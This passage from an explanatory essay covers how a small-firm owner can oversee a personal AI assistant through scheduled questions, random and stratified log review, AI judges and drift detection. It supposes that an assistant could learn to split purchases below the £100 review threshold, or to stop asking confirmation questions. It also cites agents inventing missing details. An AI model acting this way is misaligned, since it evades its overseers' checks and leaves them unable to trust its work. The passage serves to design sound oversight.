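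That method has a weakness when preferences change, because an assistant that relies on the old note will still predict a good score for a cheap ticket. Cao and colleagues report that their method remained effective when preferences shifted, but the information about a shift must have come from the comments users did make, since predictions based on old preferences cannot contain it.

### Questions on a schedule

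The argument by Liang and colleagues shows that the assistant needs a signal that doesn't depend on its own doubt. Post-action feedback is one such signal, and a scheduled question is another. The assistant could ask before every tenth client journey whether the owner still wants the cheapest fare, however sure it is. She would answer ten questions a year, and if she changed her mind, the assistant would buy between zero and nine wrong tickets, or 4.5 on average, before it next asked. She wouldn't have to notice a mistake first. The drawback is that many preferences require many questions. If the assistant has 300 notes and confirms each once a quarter, she gets 100 questions a month.

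The best evidence that an independent signal works comes from robotics. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, studied robots that learn a task from a human and ask for help when uncertain. Many such robots judge their uncertainty by checking whether several trained copies of the model disagree. If all the copies learned the same outdated behaviour, they agree and the robot doesn't ask.

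Zhao and colleagues instead put a margin around each movement the robot predicts, and adjust it whenever the human shows what the robot should have done:

new margin = old margin + (γ/p) · (e − α)

Here e is 1 if the human's movement fell outside the margin and 0 if it fell inside, α is the share of misses the designers accept, p is the probability of getting feedback at that moment, and γ (which has a different meaning from before) sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.1, one miss widens the margin as much as nine hits narrow it. Without feedback, the margin stays the same. Once the margin is wide enough, the robot starts asking for help.

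In the simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to the place a human preferred, and the human gave feedback at random 20 per cent of the time. When the preferred place changed, the share of time the human gave input rose to about 60 per cent with the new method but stayed close to 30 per cent with the method based on disagreement between copies. When the place moved in three smaller steps, the new method asked for input more often than the other method only at the second step, so gradual drift was harder to detect.

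The result also held with a real robot arm and a human operator, who switched from wiping a whiteboard in a straight line to wiping it in zigzags. In this test, software prompted the operator for the random feedback 20 per cent of the time, regardless of how certain the robot was. Like an owner answering scheduled questions, the operator did not have to notice any errors. But the prompts came far more often than any owner would accept, and each answer showed the robot the correct movement.

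An assistant that adapts to its principal might also learn to stop asking scheduled questions. *Personalizing Large Language Model Agents with Small Policy Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on that learns from a single score per interaction when a particular user wants the agent to consult memory, ask a question or answer directly. A principal is likely to give a low score to a question whose answer has not changed. Jin and colleagues prevented the add-on from changing permissions and mandatory confirmations, and scheduled questions would need the same protection.

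### Evidence from real agents and users

Liang and colleagues used only simulated users, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with real users. Other studies cover parts of the argument. Agents that lack information often fail to ask for it even when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which ten language models asked too little, a problem that grew as conversations went on, and in which agents made up missing details instead of asking. The habit varies by model. In *LHAW* (2026), a test on long tasks with incomplete instructions, Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, while GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything.

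Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on actual use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Across 500,000 sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not stop at the right moments. New users interrupted it in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. Only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements, and 32 per cent were to supply missing technical context or corrections.

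These figures show that people correct an agent while they are watching it. However, half of all turns lasted 45 seconds or less, and programmers can often see mistakes at once. The owner of the small firm may not discover that a ticket isn't exchangeable until a client moves the meeting.

Two studies followed real users over several sessions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), participants rated an agent with memory as better at following their preferences than one without. This supports storing feedback, but it does not test whether an agent can recover from an outdated note. *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents* (2025) reports a five-day pilot with seven people, three of whom stopped after the first day. Seven people are too few to estimate the dropout rate, but a method that depends on users objecting to every error needs them to take part for much longer than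 five days.

If an assistant asks questions before acting, users might even be less likely to object afterwards. *Is That Clear?* (2026) studies whether clarifying questions make people feel better understood and so change how much they rely on the answer and how critically they check it. If people do check less, an assistant that asks sensible questions about new tasks would get fewer corrections on familiar ones, where its notes are most likely to be out of date.

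## Which past decisions should be reviewed, and how many?

A scheduled review can find mistakes even if the assistant has no doubts and the owner has noticed nothing wrong. The mistakes it can find depend on which 50 of the month's 2,000 decisions she looks at. To keep the arithmetic simple, the figures below assume that the 50 are drawn at random and that she marks every wrong decision she sees. Real reviewers overlook some, so these figures are a best case.

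### What 50 random reviews can find

If a share q of all decisions is wrong, a randomly drawn decision is acceptable with probability 1 − q, and n of them are all acceptable with probability (1 − q)^n. So

P(at least one wrong decision in the sample) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong (q = 0.02), 50 reviews have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one wrong decision. The owner would find nothing wrong in about one month out of three. She would have to review 149 decisions for a 95 per cent chance. The general formula is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − q), or roughly 3/q, so catching errors that are ten times rarer takes ten times as many reviews.

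| Error rate | Wrong decisions a month | Chance that 50 reviews include one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 4% | 80 | 87% | 74 |
| 2% | 40 | 64% | 149 |
| 1% | 20 | 39% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 5% | 2,995 |

The last number is larger than the number of decisions in a month because the formula treats the month as part of a much longer stream. If the owner cared only about this month, in which two decisions were wrong, she would have to read 1,553 of the 2,000. The difference is small in the other rows. The total number of decisions matters little. Fifty random reviews are about as informative for an assistant that makes 20,000 decisions a month as for one that makes 2,000.

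In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers needed 8 to 12 minutes to check each log from an industrial AI agent for made-up information. At that speed, 50 reviews would take the owner seven to ten hours, and 149 would take 20 to 30. But most of her assistant's decisions are far simpler, and she can judge an order for printer paper in seconds. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which 40 customer-support workers each annotated about 11 cases a day without becoming less productive. They knew the context because they were judging replies to customers they were already helping, whereas the owner would often have to reconstruct it.

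Random review is slow to find a new kind of mistake. Each decision has a one in 40 chance of being selected, so on average the mistake happens 40 times before the owner sees an example. If it happens four times a month, the average wait is ten months. The mistake has to happen 119 times for the owner to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an example. The owner who found the cheap train ticket in her March review was lucky. Even if the assistant had bought a dozen such tickets that month, the sample would have had only a 26 per cent chance of including any of them.

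A sample of 50 also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If two of the 50 are wrong, the best estimate is 4 per cent, but the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.5 to 13.7 per cent, or 10 to 274 wrong decisions a month. The textbook shortcut based on the normal distribution gives −1.4 to 9.4 per cent, although an error rate can't be negative. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, calls such shortcuts unrealistic for small test sets.

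### What a clean review proves

Suppose the owner finds nothing wrong. The error rate could still be well above zero. To find the highest rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set the probability of such a sample to 5 per cent and solve for q:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 50 clean reviews, it gives an upper limit on the error rate of 6 per cent (5.8 without the approximation), or about 120 wrong decisions a month. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 samples of 50 would be clean.

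Three clean months in a row give 150 reviews and lower the limit to 2 per cent, provided that nothing relevant changed during that time. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) treats the model, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including the user, as parts of one deployment. A change in any of them may change how the agent behaves, and a statistical claim holds only for a specified distribution of runs. If the vendor replaces the language model in the third month, the first 100 clean reviews are evidence only about the previous assistant. A change in the owner's wishes has the same effect, but it is harder to tell when it happened.

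The result also covers only the decisions in the log. If the software records letters, bookings and purchases but not the invitations the assistant left unanswered, no sample can include a wrongly ignored invitation. The log therefore needs an entry for every event that reached the assistant, including those it did not act on.

### Reviewing some decisions more often

A random draw is as likely to select a thank-you note as a payment to an unknown account. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises researchers to sample rare but important categories at a higher rate, such as mental health crises, which might make up only 5 per cent of a chatbot's conversations. The owner could select decisions by the amount of money involved, whether she can still undo them, how much they differ from earlier cases, or how uncertain the assistant was.

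In stratified sampling, the software sorts all decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample of a chosen size from each. If 200 of the month's decisions were costly or hard to undo and 1,800 were routine, the owner might review 30 from the first group and 20 from the second.

| Group | Decisions | Reviewed | Found wrong | Decisions each review stands for | Estimated wrong decisions |
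|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly or hard to undo | 200 | 30 | 3 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Routine | 1,800 | 20 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Total | 2,000 | 50 | 4 | | 110 |

Four wrong decisions out of 50 would suggest an error rate of 8 per cent. That is too high, because the sample contains far more costly decisions than the month did, and the assistant got more of those wrong. The right estimate is 110 out of 2,000, or 5.5 per cent. To get it, the software divides each wrong decision by its chance of selection, π, before adding up:

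estimated q = (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over all reviewed decisions found wrong

where N is the total number of decisions. A routine decision had a one in 90 chance, so each one found wrong counts as 90. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) traces this method, inverse probability weighting, to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. It works however uneven the chances are, as long as they are known and none of them is zero.

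In this example, a new kind of mistake among the costly decisions happens about seven times on average, instead of 40, before the owner sees one. For routine decisions, the average rises from 40 to 90. The estimate of the overall error rate also becomes less reliable. Most of the 5.5 per cent estimate comes from a single wrong routine decision, such as a letter or booking. If the owner hadn't found it, the estimate would have been 1 per cent.

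The software should pick out costly or unusual decisions using simple rules, such as "any payment above £100" or "any recipient not in the address book", which it can apply to the log without consulting the assistant. This is safer than letting the assistant choose, because an assistant that mistakes a contract for a routine letter is also less likely to select it for review.

Even good review rules would have given the cheap ticket in March little extra attention, because it cost less than an exchangeable one and the assistant had bought dozens like it with high confidence. Only a rule to review decisions that are hard to undo would have helped, and only if the log recorded that the ticket was not exchangeable.

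### Why some reviews must stay random

Of the four criteria, uncertainty has attracted the most research, because it can save a lot of human work. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen claims that well-chosen questions can cut an agent's errors exponentially fast, which random questions cannot do. Suppose the owner wants to approve any purchase above a certain price, and the assistant knows only that this price is between zero and £1,000. If each question halves the remaining range, ten questions narrow it to about £1. Ten questions about random prices would leave a range of about £167 on average.

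Halving is efficient because it never returns to a range it has ruled out. If the owner later lowers her limit from £600 to £200, an assistant using this procedure will keep asking about prices close to £600. Branwen's argument is therefore strongest for learning a stable preference. A review has to check whether the learned preference is still right, including where the assistant is confident but wrong.

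*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) shows how to select cases when the aim is to estimate an average, such as an error rate. A predictive model guesses the answer for every case, and humans check some of them. The best rule selects each case with a probability proportional to the size of the error the model is likely to make on it. Nobody knows those errors in advance, so the model's uncertainty is often used instead. In the most favourable of the paper's experiments, the method needed over 80 per cent fewer human labels than random sampling without a model.

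When the assistant is confident and wrong, the method's estimates are right on average over many years but too unstable to be useful in any particular month. Suppose 40 bookings in a month follow an outdated note. The assistant is sure about them, so the selection rule gives each a one in 1,000 chance of being reviewed. In 96 per cent of months the owner sees none of them. In the remaining months she usually sees one, which counts as 1,000 wrong decisions and raises the estimated error rate by 50 percentage points.

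To prevent this, Zrnic and Candès mix the two kinds of selection:

chance of selection = (1 − τ) × chance based on uncertainty + τ × chance under a random draw

where τ is the random share. Their default when cases arrive one by one is 0.5. For the owner, that means 25 of the 50 reviews are random, and every decision has a chance of at least one in 80. On average she then sees one of the 40 outdated bookings every two months, and it counts as at most 80 wrong decisions.

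The right random share depends on how good the uncertainty scores are. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used survey data on whether Americans approved of a presidential candidate's messaging. When they trained the predictive model on little data, selection by uncertainty gave less accurate estimates than a random draw with the same budget. When they used GPT-4o to label texts for political leaning, politeness and misinformation, selecting texts by the model's stated confidence often produced wide intervals, because the model was overconfident. Their method uses an initial batch of human labels to estimate the best mix of random and uncertainty-based selection, and it was hardly ever worse than either approach alone. In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the best mix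 for ordinary uncertainty sampling had a median random share of 0.75. The paper's own sampling method did not need the extra mixing, so the right share depends on the selection rule as well as the data.

Those researchers had hundreds or thousands of labels to tune the mix with. The owner has 50 a month, and few of them show errors, so she cannot tune much. A reasonable starting point for her is to choose a fixed half of the reviewed decisions at random. The stratified scheme above is also safe in this respect, because it draws at random within each group and gives every decision some chance of review.

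Predictable selection also means that corrections reach only the decisions someone looks at. If the owner reviews only purchases above £100, the assistant gets better at those purchases. A system trained to receive fewer corrections might even learn to place two £90 orders instead of one £180 order, without any intention to deceive, because the smaller orders never lead to a correction. This risk follows from how such training works, so the firm can guard against it without having observed it. The software should make the random draw after the month has ended, and the assistant should have no access to the random numbers, so that it cannot predict from any feature of a decision that the decision will escape review.

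*Harness-Bench* (2026), a test of the software that surrounds AI agents, used a combination of this kind to check its error labels. The language model GPT-5.6 Luna classified the errors in thousands of agent logs. Humans reviewed every case that the model marked as uncertain, and two of them also labelled 100 randomly drawn logs without seeing the model's answers. Only the random sample could reveal wrong labels that the model had not marked as uncertain. It revealed at least one such case, in which both humans agreed on a set of labels that differed from the model's.

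### Using an AI judge to estimate the error rate

A language model can read even the 1,950 decisions that the owner never sees. Such an AI judge gets a log entry and predicts whether the owner would reject the decision. The tempting next step is to take its verdicts as the error rate, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that this is generally biased. Suppose 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those but also 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. It then flags

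0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 5% = 6.7%

of all decisions, more than three times the true rate. One can work backwards from 6.7 to 2 per cent if the judge's two accuracy figures are known. But in a sample of 50 with one or two wrong decisions, the owner has almost nothing from which to estimate how many wrong decisions the judge catches.

High agreement between judge and owner doesn't remove the problem. If 2 per cent of decisions are wrong, a judge that never flags anything matches the owner's verdicts 98 per cent of the time. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many common measures of agreement, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when agreement was "almost perfect". He also describes a case where using a real judge with "substantial agreement" would have led a researcher to publish a false result.

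Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a better way to combine many machine predictions with a few human labels. It lets the judge read everything and uses the human reviews to measure how far off the judge is:

estimated q = the judge's average over all decisions + the average of (human − judge) over the reviewed decisions

Both human and judge score a decision as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is acceptable. Say the judge flags 80 of the 2,000 decisions, or 4.0 per cent. The owner does a larger one-off review of 200 randomly drawn decisions and marks 14 as wrong, or 7.0 per cent. Among the same 200, the judge flagged only 9, or 4.5 per cent. The estimate is

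4.0% + (7.0% − 4.5%) = 6.5%

or 130 wrong decisions. The judge was too lenient by 2.5 points where the owner could check it, and the method assumes that it was equally lenient elsewhere. According to *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), such an estimate is correct on average whatever the sample size and however poor the judge. A poor judge only makes it less precise. The idea is older than AI judges, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that survey statisticians know this formula as the difference estimator.

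The gain in precision depends on how often judge and owner disagree about individual decisions. The 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the difference between human and judge over the n reviewed decisions, and V₂ is the variance of the judge's verdicts over all N. In the example, suppose the judge flagged 8 of the owner's 14 wrong decisions and 1 that she accepted. The interval is then 6.5 per cent plus or minus 2.7 points. From her 200 reviews alone, the owner would get 7.0 plus or minus 3.5, and she would need about 340 reviews to match the precision she gets with the judge. (These figures are approximate, because the formula treats the 200 and the 2,000 as separate samples.)

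Now suppose instead that the judge flagged only 4 of the 14 and 5 that she accepted. It still flagged 9 in total, so the estimate is again 6.5 per cent, but the margin grows to 3.9 points and the owner would be better off without the judge. *PPI++* (2023) removes this risk in large samples by giving the judge a weight, λ, between the two extremes:

estimated q = λ × the judge's average + the average of (human − λ × judge)

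Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge's scores. The software estimates the best value from the data. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, the squared correlation is 0.49 for the better judge and 0.10 for the worse one.

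In applications from other fields, the savings varied widely. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels instead of 449 to establish that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. They needed 316 instead of 799 in a study of proteins, but 5,569 instead of 6,653, about a sixth fewer, in a study of health insurance. In every application, the interval based on predictions alone missed the true value. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023), a separate check of the method, found that the method's intervals contained the true value as often as they should, unlike those of an earlier method by other researchers.

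The reviews don't have to be a simple random sample. The version by Zrnic and Candès divides each difference between human and judge by the decision's chance of selection, as in the stratified example. The owner can therefore review costly decisions more often and still use the judge for the rest.

### Where the judge stops helping

With only 50 reviews and few errors, the interval can be badly misleading. Suppose the judge flags 4.0 per cent of all decisions and agrees with the owner on all 50. The correction and the measured disagreement are then both zero, and the formula gives 4.0 per cent plus or minus 0.9. But by the rule of three, 50 cases without a disagreement are compatible with a judge that overlooks a wrong decision in up to 6 per cent of all cases, so the true error rate could be close to 10 per cent. Arawjo's software does not calculate a result from fewer than 15 human labels,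 partly because the method did badly with very few labels in earlier work. The owner's 50 labels meet that minimum, but when errors are rare, the number of errors in the sample matters more than the number of labels.

The correction also has to be recent, because the original method assumes that the reviewed decisions come from the same distribution as the rest. Suppose the owner finds in January that the judge is too lenient by 2.5 points, and adds 2.5 points to its average every month until June. She is assuming that neither her wishes nor the assistant's work has changed in a way that affects the judge, and drift would break that assumption. She should also give her own verdict before she sees the judge's, as the human reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* did. If she tends to go along with the judge, the measured difference shrinks towards zero and the judge's bias stays in the corrected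 average.

A more basic problem arises when the judge relies on the same outdated notes as the assistant. If the notes include "book the cheapest fare", the judge passes a cheap fare even if the owner no longer wants one. If she reviews only what the judge flags, she will never see these tickets. If she also reviews random decisions, the estimate remains correct on average, because each such ticket she finds counts as a difference between her and the judge. But the judge adds no information about this kind of error, so she can find these tickets only through her random sample.

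*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested how well agents review their own decisions when they have no new information. The agents sorted computer security alerts into those to dismiss and those to pass on to a human analyst. When two of the methods added a review stage in the same context, the F1 score, which combines the share of real threats found with the share of alarms that were justified, fell from 0.665 to 0.550 with one and from 0.669 to 0.371 with the other. The review often reinterpreted existing information, and it turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse. The test didn't involve preferences, since the correct answer for a security alert doesn't depend on anyone's taste, but the result is still a reason not to let the assistant review its own past decisions.

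Other results look much better. In *Harness-Bench*, the AI model and each of the two humans assigned exactly the same error labels in 97 or 98 per cent of logs, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. In the Airbnb pilot, the verdicts of human and AI reviewers correlated above 0.9. But in both cases the judge had the information it needed. The Airbnb reviewers checked whether a support worker's annotations matched the conversation, and in Harness-Bench the evidence for an error was in the log. Airbnb did not use AI to identify missing knowledge, such as a policy that the system should have consulted but didn't, because that required understanding the operation. The owner's unstated change of mind about train tickets is missing knowledge of this sort.

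It therefore helps to give the judge different information from the assistant's, such as the owner's latest corrections and recent messages, and to run it on a different language model. This works if she has mentioned her new preference somewhere; otherwise, only her own review can reveal it.

All these methods can miss rare, severe errors or catch them too late. Suppose the assistant pays money into the wrong account once in 10,000 decisions, or about once every five months. Reviewing a random sample of one in 40 decisions would take nearly 17 years on average to find such a payment. Reviewing 30 of the 200 costliest decisions would take just under three years. A judge that reads every entry could flag the payment within the month if the log shows what is wrong with it, but the money would already be gone. For such errors, the owner needs a safeguard that works beforehand, such as approving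 every payment to a new account herself or limiting how much the assistant can spend.

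## How often should the review run, and when is a change real?

An outdated note does damage until someone corrects it, and how long that takes depends largely on how often the owner reviews the notes. Daily reviews would be more trouble for her than the mistakes they prevent. With a yearly review, a wrong note could stay in force for months.

### The cheapest interval

Suppose drift begins about once in 100 days, a rate λ of 0.01 per day. Undetected drift costs her £20 a day (c), roughly what she would lose if the system wasted a dozen £50 train tickets a month. Reviewing 50 decisions takes an hour of her time, which she values at £40 (R).

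If she reviews every T days, the reviews cost R/T a day. Drift can begin at any point between two reviews, so on average it runs for T/2 days before the next one. Together this gives

cost per day = R/T + λcT/2

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where they are equal:

T = √(2R/(λc)) = √(80/0.2) = 20 days

Reviews then cost her £2 a day and undiscovered drift another £2, for a total of £4. Reviewing every 30 days would cost £4.33 a day, and reviewing weekly £6.41. Nobody knows λ exactly, but a rough guess will do. If her guess is four times too high or too low, her interval is wrong by a factor of two and her costs rise by 25 per cent.

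The formula comes from maintenance theory, where engineers must decide how often to test equipment such as standby generators and stored missiles, whose failures stay hidden until someone tests them. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives it and notes that it has the same form as a classic rule for how often to reorder stock. The square root is an approximation that works when drift is rare compared with reviews. In this example, the chapter's exact equations give a review every 19.4 days to minimize the cost until the drift is found, or every 21.5 days to minimize the cost per day.

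The formula also assumes that every review finds any drift that exists. If a review finds it only with probability p, the average delay grows from T/2 to T(1/p − 1/2), and the best interval becomes

T = √(R / (λc(1/p − 1/2)))

With p at one half, the best interval between reviews is about 11.5 days, and the daily cost rises from £4 to £6.93. With the 26 per cent chance of catching one of a dozen cheap tickets, the interval is less than eight days. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution to the general problem, for tests that take time and can miss a failure. However, more frequent reviews help only if each one brings a fresh chance of catching the mistake. If the owner doesn't recognise a certain kind of mistake, she will miss it every time.

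Another assumption is that drift continues until a review finds it. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* instead considers failures whose symptoms appear after a delay, which can completely change how often to review. If the owner would notice every spoiled ticket within ten days anyway, the cheapest policy would be not to review tickets at all, which would cost £2 a day. Reviews are worth most for mistakes that nobody would otherwise notice, such as an invitation the assistant wrongly ignored.

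Some notes matter only at one time of year. The owner should check the note about year-end presents in late November, whatever schedule the formula gives.

### Telling a change from a bad month

If a single wrong ticket has an obvious cause, the owner can correct the note at once without any statistics. Unrelated mistakes, such as a clumsy letter in one review and a double booking in the next, are harder to judge because she has to decide whether the assistant has become worse or the sample was unlucky.

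The statistician E. S. Page published a method for this in 1954, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses over several reviews:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of wrong decisions in batch t, and k is an allowance that the chart subtracts each time. The chart signals an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. Suppose the normal error rate is 2 per cent, or one error per batch of 50, and the owner wants to know if it rises to 6 per cent. She sets k to 1.8 and h to 4.

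| Batch | Errors, x | x − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 4.8 (alarm) |

The chart gives an alarm because high counts follow one another. No single batch would have been enough to show that the error rate had changed, since even at an unchanged rate of 2 per cent, one batch in 13 contains three or more errors and one in 56 contains four or more.

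Making any such rule less prone to false alarms also makes it slower to detect a real change. The next table compares the chart with simpler rules that use one batch at a time.

| Rule for an alarm | False alarms at a 2% error rate | Average delay after a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in a batch | one in 13 batches | 1.7 batches |
| 4 or more | one in 56 | 2.8 batches |
| 5 or more | one in 312 | 5.6 batches |
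| CUSUM, k = 1.8, h = 4 | about one in 530 | about 4.2 batches |

The chart is faster than the rule of five and less prone to false alarms. But its delay of 4.2 batches is about 210 reviewed decisions, or nearly three months at one review every 20 days. A lower h would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

A chart should include only batches that the software draws the same way. If the owner reviews 25 random decisions and 25 costly ones, she should chart the random 25 and halve k to 0.9. Otherwise, a month with more costly decisions in the sample could look like drift.

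She also needs to know the assistant's normal error rate. If it had been 4 per cent from the beginning, each batch would contain two errors on average, S would tend to rise, and the alarm would eventually sound even though nothing had changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classic methods often require the distribution before the change to be known or simple, which is impractical for language model output. According to *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed baseline may also be inadequate for agents that learn, and an assistant that takes corrections is one.

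The worst case is a decline that starts on the first day, because there is no healthy period to compare with. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), models got worse from the first turn of a conversation. In a replay of recorded sessions, the best detector found under 7 per cent of the changes. The owner can partly avoid this problem by setting k from the error rate she will tolerate, instead of estimating it from the assistant's first months. An alarm then means the assistant is not good enough, whether or not it used to be better.

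### Votes on individual notes

*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) shows that some memory software already keeps a score for every note, and that these scores work like a poorly adjusted CUSUM. ExpeL, one such system, starts a new note at 2 points, adds one for each vote for it, subtracts one for each vote against it, and deletes the note at zero. After 60 good bookings, the note "book the cheapest fare" would have 62 points. If the cheapest fare then became the wrong choice for every booking, the assistant would have to make 62 bad bookings before ExpeL deleted the note. If it became wrong for only a quarter of bookings, because the owner had changed their mind only about client visits, the score would keep rising.

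The max(0, …) in Page's formula solves the first problem because it keeps S from falling below zero, so a long good record cannot offset later failures. The second problem needs different weights. Equal votes test whether a note that was right 95 per cent of the time is now wrong 95 per cent of the time. To detect a fall from 95 to 75 per cent, one failure should count about as much as seven successes. Zhou and colleagues calculate that these weights find the change within 41 uses, 5.7 times faster than equal votes, with a false alarm only once in about 160,000 uses. For the owner's chart, where errors rise from 2 to 6 per cent, the same formula makes one error count as much as 26 acceptable decisions, which gives the allowance of 1.8 per batch.

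In tests on questions whose answers had changed, five language models gave 7 to 13.5 times as many outdated answers with counters like those in ExpeL and a similar system as with the method Zhou and colleagues propose. But those were factual questions, and a program checked the answers. The owner gives a verdict on only one decision in 40, so for a note that the assistant uses a few times a month, even the best weights would take years to adjust.

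### A detector that also checks the judge

An AI judge that reads every log entry gives a detector far more data. But if the share of decisions the judge flags rises from 4 to 7 per cent, the assistant may have got worse, or the vendor may have updated the judge.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) checks whether a change in scores comes from the judge by using anchors, a fixed set of examples that humans have already scored. The judge repeatedly rescores these anchors alongside its regular work. Because the examples and the human scores stay the same, a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human scores can only come from the judge. If both the regular scores and the anchor scores set off an alarm within a certain window, the method attributes the change to the judge.

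Both alarms start with an imaginary stake of 1 and bet on each new score against the assumption that nothing has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. This makes it safe to check the result after every observation. An ordinary significance test doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's simulations of streams where nothing had changed, a common significance test repeated at every step gave a false alarm in 75 per cent of streams, compared with 3 per cent for the betting method.

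Li also replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, after a median of about 500 items, which would be a week of the small-firm assistant's decisions. When Li made the judge stricter instead, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the first dataset. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed the judge's change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

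The owner's reference set could serve as the anchors. But Li assumes that the human scores remain valid, and they don't if the owner changes her mind. A judge working from her latest messages would disagree with her old verdicts, and the method would wrongly report a fault in the judge. She would have to rescore some anchors herself from time to time.

### Earning less supervision

If reviews keep finding no problems, the owner will want to do fewer of them. Manufacturers wanted to do the same with inspections, and in 1943 H. F. Dodge published a rule for it in *A Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes the steps. An inspector checks every item until i in a row are free of defects, then checks only a fraction f of the items. At the first defect, the inspector goes back to checking every item.

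With i = 50 and f = 1/40, the owner's workload would rise with the assistant's error rate. Of the 2,000 decisions a month, she would check on average about 53 at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, 130 at 2 per cent and 720 at 6 per cent. She has no time to check 720, so she could run the plan separately for each kind of decision. One bad train ticket would then put all train bookings back under full inspection without affecting orders for printer paper.

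Dodge guaranteed a limit on the average share of defective items that get through, assuming production is "in statistical control". Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same probability of being defective, independently of the others. Drift breaks that assumption. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without it, but a higher one, because the limit has to hold in more cases.

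The guarantee also depends on inspectors catching defective goods before they leave the factory, so for the assistant, full inspection has to mean approving each decision before it takes effect. Another drawback is the sudden jump from inspecting a small sample to inspecting everything. Mikami (1956), in *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production*, offered a more gradual plan with several levels, in which the inspector moves only one level up or down at a time.

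In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) apply a similar idea to AI agents. They give each skill its own level of autonomy, so an assistant could order paper on its own but still need approval for its letters to clients.

| Level | What the agent may do | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observe, without producing anything | Guides the agent's conclusions |
| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews all of them |
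| L1 | Propose outputs for use | Approves each before it takes effect |
| L2 | Act independently under monitoring | Steps in for exceptions |

From L0 upwards, a skill can be promoted only if the share of its outputs needing correction is below a set limit and lower than it was three review windows earlier. If a validated quality score exists, enough outputs must also pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections exceed a second limit or the requests become too unfamiliar. Dodge's plan relaxes automatically after i good items and reacts to a single defect, whereas Weber and Taneja use a rate so that ordinary mistakes don't keep moving a skill between levels.

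Two of these rules need repair. Read literally, they would never promote an agent that needed no corrections in either window, because its correction rate cannot fall below zero. At L2 the human looks only at exceptions, so the correction rate may fall because nobody is checking the other decisions. Reviewing a continuing random sample would fix that, provided the reviewer pays attention. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a deployment reaches the level with human approval only if its log contains evidence that people really considered what they approved.

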